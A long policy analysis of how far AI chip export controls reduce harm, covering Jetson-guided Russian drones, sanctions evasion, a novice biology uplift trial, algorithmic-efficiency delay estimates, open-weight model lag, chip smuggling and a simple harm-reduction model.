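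The reply is fairly convincing for harms that require the best model available, such as breaking into a network whose defenders use equally good AI. It is much weaker for harms that require only a fixed level of capability, such as producing abuse images or scamming pensioners. Home hardware has been able to run models good enough for these uses for years.

It also fails if the weights of powerful models are stolen or, as is more common at present, published by their developers. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

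Better defensive AI also does not always protect users in time. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 succeeded because users had not yet received the repairs for flaws the defenders had already found and fixed. A better defensive model would have helped only if it had shortened that delay.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat. Even then, they advise against extending the controls to gaming cards, because no government could recall the cards people already own. Ball adds that if chips began monitoring what their owners run, people might move their AI to an underground market. A government could still require limits on new cards, but the old ones would keep working for years, and each new open model that fits on them would make them more capable.

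## Harms that need no advanced AI chips

People do most deliberate harm with ordinary weapons and electronics and their own skill. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. In 2016, a single attacker killed 86 people in Nice with a rented lorry. No limit on AI chips would have prevented these deaths. Such a limit can prevent only the harm that AI adds, so anyone judging it needs to know how much of a given harm people could do without AI.

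It can be hard to tell whether a drone attack needed advanced AI chips. Some drones use no AI, others use a little on a cheap onboard computer, and a few attacks may depend on large models in a data centre, but journalists call many of these drones "AI drones".

### What guides a drone

Most of the small drones that both armies fly in Ukraine have a human pilot who watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio. The chip that keeps the drone level costs a few dollars and runs no AI. UN human rights monitors attributed about 30 per cent of civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 to short-range drones, more than to any other weapon.

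Long-range drones can fly without a pilot or AI to coordinates entered before launch. The best known is the Shahed 136, an Iranian design that Russia now builds. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, cites an estimate that Russia made at least 4,700 of them in the first eight months of 2024.

AI becomes useful when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link or blocks satellite navigation. A small computer on the drone can then compare the camera's pictures with stored images of the terrain, or recognise a target and steer towards it for the last part of the flight. Until recently a pilot generally still had to confirm the target, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*

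Military planners can also use large models in data centres to sort intercepted messages and satellite images and to propose targets. That work needs advanced AI chips, but the weapon they then use may be a piloted drone or an artillery shell.

| Weapon | Chips it uses | Controls on those chips |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a human pilot | Cheap flight-control and radio chips | Sanctions on ordinary electronics |
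| Drone or missile that flies to fixed coordinates | Satellite-navigation receiver and ordinary processors | Sanctions on ordinary electronics |
| Drone that guides itself to the target at the end | Small embedded module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin | Sanctions on ordinary electronics |
| Any weapon whose targets a large model proposes | Advanced AI chips on the ground, ordinary chips on board | Denial of sale and remote-access rules for the chips on the ground |

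The Jetson Orin NX, an embedded module, is too slow to be covered by the AI-chip rules. It is advertised at up to 157 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. Half of that speed comes from skipping zeros, which TPP does not count, so the module's TPP is about 630, roughly an eighth of the main US threshold.

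Even a Jetson is faster than the job requires. The vehicle-recognition program in the earlier example needs 10 billion FLOP per picture, so examining 30 pictures a second takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations per second, or 0.4 per cent of the module's peak speed. Matching terrain takes extra computation, and no program reaches the peak, but a chip a tenth as fast could probably still do the job. Governments would have to restrict the processors in ordinary phones to keep an army from getting any suitable chip.

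An army without such chips can defeat jamming in other ways. Since 2024, both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that unwind a long optical fibre behind them, so the pilot can control them without a radio signal.

### Nvidia modules in recovered weapons

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people nearby. Its operators had launched it towards a petrol station, but software on an Nvidia Jetson Orin chose the exact point to strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays a *New York Times* investigation. The software could recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear the apartment building on its way to the chosen target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented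 case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

Ukrainian investigators have reported Jetson Orins in four families of Russian weapons: the Molniya, a smaller attack drone called the V2U, an upgraded Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identified a Jetson module in a fifth weapon, the Lancet-3. These weapons do not always need AI. A pilot can also fly the V2U over a mobile-phone network, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.

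These reports come mainly from Ukraine, which wants its partners to cut off Russia's supplies. Ukrainian intelligence says this is why it publishes the parts it finds, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). But Nvidia confirmed that the modules in photographs of the recovered drones were Jetson Orins. The evidence about the missile is weaker, because the agency found a module in the wreckage but said only that it might have been for AI guidance.

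Nvidia says it does not sell Jetsons in Russia and cannot track them after a sale. The cheapest version costs $249, and resellers offer used ones. Markings on the chip in the missile indicate that it was packaged in March 2025, three years after the United States and its allies tightened their restrictions on exports to Russia.

The newer controls on AI chips would not have helped. Nvidia's location-tracking tool covers data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the chip bills in Congress concern advanced processors, chipmaking equipment and remote access. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that US officials are considering rules for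 Jetsons too, though they had apparently not decided whether to cover any model.

Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility of putting their proposed security processor inside military drones, so that rival armies could prove to each other that a human must approve each strike. They call the idea "quite speculative", partly because nobody knows how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip once a war begins. A replacement would be easy to find, since a Jetson costs $249.

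### How well sanctions kept ordinary chips from Russia

A control on Jetsons would work much like the sanctions on ordinary electronics that the United States, the European Union and their allies imposed on Russia after February 2022. Those sanctions prioritize 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, from chips to machine tools.

Russia now imports much less of these goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a report by the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, found that the value of these imports was down by more than half for an extended period, although the war had increased Russia's need for them. Direct shipments from the sanctioning countries almost stopped. China's share of the remaining imports rose from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent. In two important categories of chips, including processors, Hong Kong replaced the lost suppliers,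 so many of the chips may still have come from Western companies by a longer route.

Russia also paid China about four times as much for the listed goods in 2025 as China's other customers did. But the markup on chips and other electronics was among the smallest, and for most of the war Russia's average price from all suppliers was less than 50 per cent above the world price. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the sanctions caused these price differences. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022. It was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods.

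Even at four times the retail price, a Jetson module would cost Russia about $1,000. That is a noticeable expense for a small drone but a minor one for a long-range drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

There is less evidence on delay. Britain's Ministry of Defence judged that sanctions had increased the time and cost of acquiring goods, according to RBC-Ukraine. But some parts moved quickly. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined an Iranian-made Shahed recovered in April 2023 and found a component that a Chinese company had made that January. Hayes, whose study draws on the organisation's fieldwork, also describes a Russian cruise missile that investigators documented two months after its production. These cases show that supply could be fast, but they don't show how fast it usually was, because a missile left unfinished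 for lack of a part leaves no wreckage for investigators to examine.

Meanwhile, Russia's missile output rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month by the end of 2023, according to Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024). Production can rise while imports fall if arms factories get scarce parts first and civilian companies go without. KSE Institute's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) reports that Russia still imported more than $22 billion of components critical to its arms industry in the first ten months of 2023.

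Russia has replaced some foreign parts with its own. In one Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the components dated 2021 but more than 90 per cent of those dated 2023 or 2024. This is a single missile, and many of the parts were simple ones such as voltage regulators. Drones still depended almost entirely on imports. Investigators identified the maker of more than 1,400 components from 20 Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 were foreign. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence still thought Russia could not fully replace foreign high-tech parts.

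The sanctions made arms production more expensive and probably limited its growth, but they did not prevent it. Restrictions on Jetsons would probably have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware estimates that Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of Jetson Orin NX modules a year, perhaps millions. An army fitting them to 1,000 drones a month would need only 12,000 a year, and each module is smaller than a bank card.

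Russia's experience is a less useful guide to controls on H100s. Conflict Armament Research's sample of components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons includes products from about 300 companies, and many of those products are interchangeable. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Training a leading model also takes more than 100,000 working chips, while an army can use each Jetson it obtains.

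Hundreds of the supply chains the investigators traced for ordinary parts passed through a handful of large distributors. Better checks by those distributors could reduce the supply to weapons makers, whether or not the parts are related to AI.

### What skilled people did before capable AI

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own production building. It also employed trained biologists and spent years trying to make biological weapons, but as far as investigators could establish, those attempts killed nobody.

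In June 2017, when no language model could write a useful program of any length, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million.

AI could still increase the danger from attacks like these by giving more people the skill to carry them out. These attacks show how much harm skilled people could do, but not how many people had the skill. If AI lets a hundred groups do what only one could do before, the danger can grow enormously even if no single attack is worse than earlier ones.

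AI already does much of the skilled work in cyberattacks, as it did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. A state that employs good hackers can use leading models to attack more targets with the same staff. Someone with no training may be able to attempt an intrusion they could not have attempted before.

Much of the difficulty in biology is physical. A model can explain a procedure, but someone still has to carry it out without contaminating the samples and notice when something goes wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests that even trained people can struggle with this, so a model's high score on written biology questions doesn't show how much it would help a beginner.

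### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells.

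Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
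| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is well within what chance would produce. The difference in the second row is more suggestive but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

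After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of people finished with the internet alone, this ratio implies that 8.7 per cent would finish with AI, with a range from about 4.6 to 15.5 per cent.

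The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. Even if AI had tripled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

The way participants used the models helps explain the weak result. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Forty per cent of the group with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might benefit more, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer.

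Participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one complete project. But the trial may underestimate the help available today, because models have improved greatly since then and people have had more practice with them. The best models at the start were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it does not show what current models would do.

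A shortage of chips would hardly change the effect, whatever its size. The heaviest user in the trial consumed 1.4 million tokens. If the model had 300 billion active parameters, processing those tokens required 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 35 minutes on one H100.

### Necessary, helpful or irrelevant

For any attack, AI can be a necessary step, a help that makes success likelier or faster, or irrelevant. To decide which, compare the actor's chance of success with AI to the same actor's chance without it:

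share of successes that depend on AI = 1 − (chance without AI ÷ chance with AI)

If the actor has almost no chance of succeeding without AI but a real chance with it, the share is close to 1 and AI is necessary. If the two chances are about equal, the share is close to 0 and AI is irrelevant unless it saves a lot of time or labour. A share in between means that AI helps but is not necessary. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 gives a share of about 30 per cent for a typical laboratory task. The share would be 62 per cent at the upper end of their interval, and at the lower end AI would prevent no failures.

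Saving time matters because an actor who works faster can make more attempts. Even if an intelligence service would eventually get into every network on its list without AI, it may get into ten times as many each year with AI.

The answer also depends on who the attacker is:

| Attack | Untrained person | State with experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Strike with a piloted drone | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
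| Sending a million individually written scam messages | Necessary | Helpful, because it replaces hundreds of writers |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | Necessary in most cases | Helpful, because the same staff can attack more targets |
| Producing a known virus in a laboratory | Helpful at most, on the evidence from mid-2025 | Mostly irrelevant |

These are judgements, and the last row is the least certain. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme decades before language models existed, so a state that wants to repeat known work does not need them. A state that wants to design something new might get real help from specialised biological models. For an untrained person, AI could go from "helpful" to "necessary" if a better model raised the chance of success from negligible to substantial.

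Defences can also change how much an attack depends on AI. AI was irrelevant to most drone strikes until jamming became widespread, and then it became helpful. If armies could cut the optical fibres that control some drones as reliably as they jam radio signals, AI might become necessary for many strikes.

A harm that requires AI may not require advanced chips, and the people who depend most on AI often need the fewest chips. A $249 module can run the AI a drone needs to find its target without a pilot. An untrained hacker needs a capable model, but can use one through an ordinary account or download one. Chip controls mostly restrict states and large companies, which can often do the same harm with skilled staff instead, though more slowly or on a smaller scale.

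## How long the protection lasts

A control that keeps a dangerous model out of an actor's reach today may not do so in two years, even if nobody evades it. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a model in which a developer turns money into compute and compute into performance:

compute = f(investment), which depends on how many operations a dollar buys

performance = f(compute), which depends on how good the training methods are

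Compute gets cheaper over time, and training methods improve so that less of it is needed. Between 2006 and 2021, the compute that a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Chip controls make chips scarce or expensive for certain buyers, but they don't affect training methods, which a restricted developer can read about as easily as anyone else unless the inventors keep them secret.

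### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leaders

Pilz and colleagues describe two results of this improvement. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model each year, so those who spend most stay ahead.

Their example has three actors: a large investor trying to build the best model in the world, a company that spends a good deal without trying to lead, and an individual or small research group. A model gains some dangerous ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. The large investor is the first to train one, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a far better model.

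Leading developers have also been raising their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Higher spending widens their lead but doesn't slow the access effect, so the individual still reaches Capability X.

Large developers lose their lead when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them and small developers have caught up. Many misuses also have a practical ceiling. Once a cloned voice can fool a victim's relatives, the fraudster gains little from a better one.

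Below the ceiling, leaders can use their better models to defend others against some threats, but not all. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

### The delay in years

The access effect gives a simple estimate of how long a shortage of compute holds someone back. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes *C* FLOP today and an actor can obtain only *A*. Let *R* be *C* ÷ *A*, and let *g* be the factor by which better methods reduce the requirement each year. After *t* years the requirement is *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ. The actor can meet it when this equals *A*, which happens when *g*ᵗ = *R*. Taking logarithms gives:

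t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The table applies four of them to the leading training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Compute the actor has | R | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of what the run needs | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 750 H100s for a year | 53 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
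| A hundredth of what the run needs | 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Eight A100s for a year | 16,000 | 8.8 years | 5.4 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |

These are the waits before the actor could start training, which would take another year with 750 H100s or eight A100s. The figures for the eight A100s are the least reliable, because they assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate for years and that a model trained with 1/16,000 of the compute could have the same abilities.

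Because the formula uses logarithms, even severe restrictions add fairly short delays. If *g* is 6, a control that removes 90% of an actor's chips adds 1.3 years, whether the actor started with 100,000 chips or 1,000. A control that removes half adds less than five months. The control is responsible only for this added delay, since an actor who could never have afforded the chips would have had to wait anyway.

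If the actor's own compute grows by a factor of *h* each year, the delay shortens further, to *t* = ln(R) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h)). For an actor who can keep buying hardware on a fixed budget, *h* is about 1.4 if compute per dollar improves at its historical rate. This cuts the 2.6-year delay to 2.2 years.

For some dangerous models, compute controls cause no delay at all, because *R* is already below 1. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in three days.

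### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others that covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only the main stage of training. Since then, developers have improved models a great deal through later stages, such as training them to reason at length before answering.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then had to separate the gains that came from better methods from those that came from more compute, for which they used this equation:

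capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained the different sizes within each family in the same way. On average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

The main weakness is the uncertainty in *k*. Two of the Llama families gave yearly gains of 4× and 5×, but the third gave 20×, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1× (no gain) to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third family's result but had no strong reason to exclude it. If extra compute helps less than assumed, better methods must explain more of the progress.

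The highest estimates measure the rate at which followers catch up, which can exceed the rate of progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) looks for the model that reached a given test score with the least training compute, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Followers can move faster because they know that the goal is possible and can train on text written by the leaders' models, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out.

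The median of MIRI's estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a 16-fold yearly gain, and the weighted average is about 60-fold, using weights that the researcher chose by judgement. The estimates vary widely by score, from twofold at one to 30,000-fold at another. The researcher expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

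A critic commenting on the post thought the method was unreliable and pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, and predicted that the compute needed to reach a particular score would fall about 13-fold in a year. MIRI's researcher also thought that was quite likely.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues for much lower figures. It estimates that improvements to the core training method since 2018 add up to perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30 to 40 per cent a year, excluding the adoption of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and one later correction to how developers size their models. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data. It also argues that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which would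 make them less useful to someone with few chips.

The essay's best example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, even counting cheaper hardware. The essay's writer admits having no experience training language models, but this comparison doesn't depend on expertise.

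Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most of the gain probably comes from data, and warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If the gain does come from data, it may spread unevenly. Anyone can distil from a model they can use, but a leading developer can keep private the material it buys from human experts.

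The catch-up rate, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, matters most for judging a control against misuse, because an attacker wants a fixed ability and can use whatever the leaders have made available. An estimate of 3 times a year therefore looks low, but 60 times probably overstates the fall, because small models tend to do better on tests than in real use. A range of 6 to 16 times a year seems reasonable for planning. At those rates, an actor with a hundredth of the necessary compute would wait between 1.7 and 2.6 years.

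### Published and stolen weights

All these delays apply only if the actor has to train the model, and an actor with published or stolen weights can skip that step. The real delay is therefore the shortest of three periods: the time until the actor can afford the training, the time until somebody publishes an equally capable model, and the time until somebody steals one.

The company with 750 H100s would have to wait 1.4 to 2.2 years before it could start training a model like today's best. At present, a comparable open-weight model would usually be published sooner, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best models overall.

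| What the comparison covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| Hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI, July 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI, July 2026) | 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 (AISI, July 2026) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

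For its general figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open model can pass with a slightly lower estimated score than the leading model. Requiring a higher score gives the six-month figure. The average lag between January 2023 and October 2025 was three months, so the gap has not obviously been closing.

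*How far behind are open models* reports that public tests understate the gap between open models and the best released models by almost a factor of two. Leading developers also hold back some of their best models, so an open model that is four months behind the best released model may be further behind the best one that exists.

The results on hacking agree fairly well. The security group Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 separate hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a complete simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer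 tests.

Open models have lagged a few months behind closed ones, but this may not hold for every new ability. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

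An ability may also become cheaper to use once open models have it. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, however.

Chip controls can lengthen the lag if they slow the developers who publish their weights. But a single developer with enough chips can end the lag for everyone by publishing its weights. Theft could end it sooner, since a thief need not wait for a release.

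### Chips already sold

Controls on new sales do not cover chips that people already own or rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main US suppliers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and about 9 million of them are available to rent. The leading training run needs 145,000, less than 1 per cent of the number sold.

These chips stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that developers have kept using earlier generations for roughly four years to train leading models. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips still relied mainly on the H100's generation, which first shipped in 2022. A chip can remain useful much longer for running models, as the A100 has.

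New chips are quickly overtaking old ones in total computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity kept growing at that rate, the chips in use today would make up 40 per cent of the total in a year and 16 per cent in two. Requiring security features in every new chip would therefore cover most of the world's capacity fairly soon.

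That is less reassuring about misuse, because the old chips remain in use and better methods let them train a larger number of dangerous models each year.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range is right only if almost all smuggling has been discovered. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated the number smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

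Trade records also suggest a large flow of smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Criminal cases suggest how large individual smuggling schemes can be. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others connected with the company. They allege that a company in South-East Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction and that at least $510 million worth went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke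 its rules. The authorities later arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

These are allegations, and the dollar figures can be converted only roughly into computing power. At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips. That is less than a tenth of what the leading training run needs, but 18 times the 750 H100s at which the remote-access rule starts to apply.

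Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for two leading training runs at once if one developer had them all, so the wide uncertainty about the total matters less than it seems to. But smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, who also get no technical support from Nvidia. Smuggling therefore helps Chinese companies run and fine-tune models more than it helps any one of them train a leading model. Location verification could expose some of the smuggling, but only for chips that have it.

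### Chips from outside the United States

China's own chips are a small but growing source of computing power outside the controls. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from US companies. Huawei's output would be about 1 to 2 per cent of the US total.

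This is still a lot of compute in absolute terms. A B300 does roughly 2.3 times as much work as an H100, so Huawei's output for the year would be between about 140,000 and 370,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for one or two leading training runs at a time if the chips were all used for that purpose, but they go to many customers. Feith also says that Huawei's latest chip still lags behind the H100 from 2022, so a developer would have to connect more of them. US controls on chipmaking equipment may slow Huawei's growth, but US export licences cannot control finished Huawei chips.

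### Training spread over many sites

If developers could train a leading model on ordinary machines scattered across the internet, a regulator would have no large data centre to find or large purchase to block. Ansari's survey described models of up to 10 billion parameters trained this way. The best known of that size is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained on about a trillion tokens in 2024. By the training rule, its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

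In March 2026 another group reported Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The group described the run as the largest of its kind. It used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the leading training run.

The size of these runs grew eightfold in about 16 months, or nearly fivefold a year. If that continued and training methods also became six times more efficient each year, the extended formula implies that such a network would be about two years away from being able to train a model as good as the one from today's leading run. However, the growth rate is unreliable because it comes from only two data points. Participants need machines with a lot of memory, and the network has to keep working as people join and leave. Larger runs also need many more participants or much better machines,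 and ordinary controls can apply to participants who provide data-centre chips.

### Signs that a control is eroding

Regulators can follow several measurements to see whether a control still works.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models at hacking | 6 to 7 months (October 2026) | The lag shrinks, especially on private tests |
| Compute used by the cheapest model with a given dangerous ability | No agreed figure | It falls below what uncontrolled hardware can supply |
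| Mismatch in server trade between Malaysia and China | $3.2 billion over 2024 and 2025 | It grows, or a similar one appears for another country |
| Huawei's output as a share of US output | 1 to 2 per cent (2026 estimate) | The share rises, or one developer gets most of the chips |
| Largest internet-wide training run as a share of the leading run | About a thousandth (March 2026) | The share rises |
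| Extra price that buyers pay for smuggled chips | No reliable public figure | It falls towards the legal price |

The price of smuggled chips would be particularly informative, because it reflects smuggling that investigators miss. If a chip costs twice as much in Shenzhen as in Singapore, the control is still making chips scarce. If the prices are nearly equal, either smugglers are meeting demand or buyers have switched to alternatives, such as rented or domestic chips.

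The number of prosecutions is harder to interpret. US prosecutors had brought at least five cases over alleged routes for Nvidia equipment into China by December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. More cases could mean that smuggling has increased or that investigators have become better at finding it. A rise in cases would suggest that enforcement is working if the black-market price also rose, but that smugglers are still getting enough chips through if the price fell.

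## Measuring protection that is partial

A control that some attackers evade, or that lasts only two years, may still prevent a good deal of harm. Deciding whether it is worth its cost requires an estimate of how much harm it would prevent. A simple model can produce this estimate from four numbers for each pathway. The model is a way of organising guesses, not an established method. Figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

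### Four numbers for each pathway

Choose a period, such as the next five years, and list the pathways to serious harm and the actors who might take them. If two kinds of actor would use a pathway very differently, give each its own line. Then estimate for each line:

- Share of expected harm (*w*): how much of all the expected harm this line would cause without the control. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its size, and the shares add up to 1.
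- Coverage (*c*): the share of attempts that depend on the controlled chips.
- Effectiveness (*e*): the share of those attempts that the control stops.
- Displacement (*s*): the share of the harm from stopped attempts that happens anyway, because the attackers switch to another route.

The control then reduces expected harm by:

reduction = sum of w × c × e × (1 − s) over all the lines

Whatever remains is the residual risk. In the example below, "large-scale AI misuse" means misuse that needs many advanced chips, "older hardware" means AI misuse on old, consumer or rented machines, and "conventional means" are methods that involve little or no AI.

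| Pathway | w | c | e | s | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale AI misuse | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.151 |
| Older hardware | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Conventional means | 0.2 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 0.164 |

This control prevents about 16 per cent of the expected harm, nearly all of it in the first line. Even a control that stopped every attempt that depended on the chips and displaced nobody would prevent only 32 per cent, because the rest of the harm doesn't depend on the chips.

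Coverage cannot be higher than the share of successes that depend on AI. The central estimate from the trial with 153 novices implies that this share is about 30 per cent for a typical laboratory task, with a very wide margin of error.

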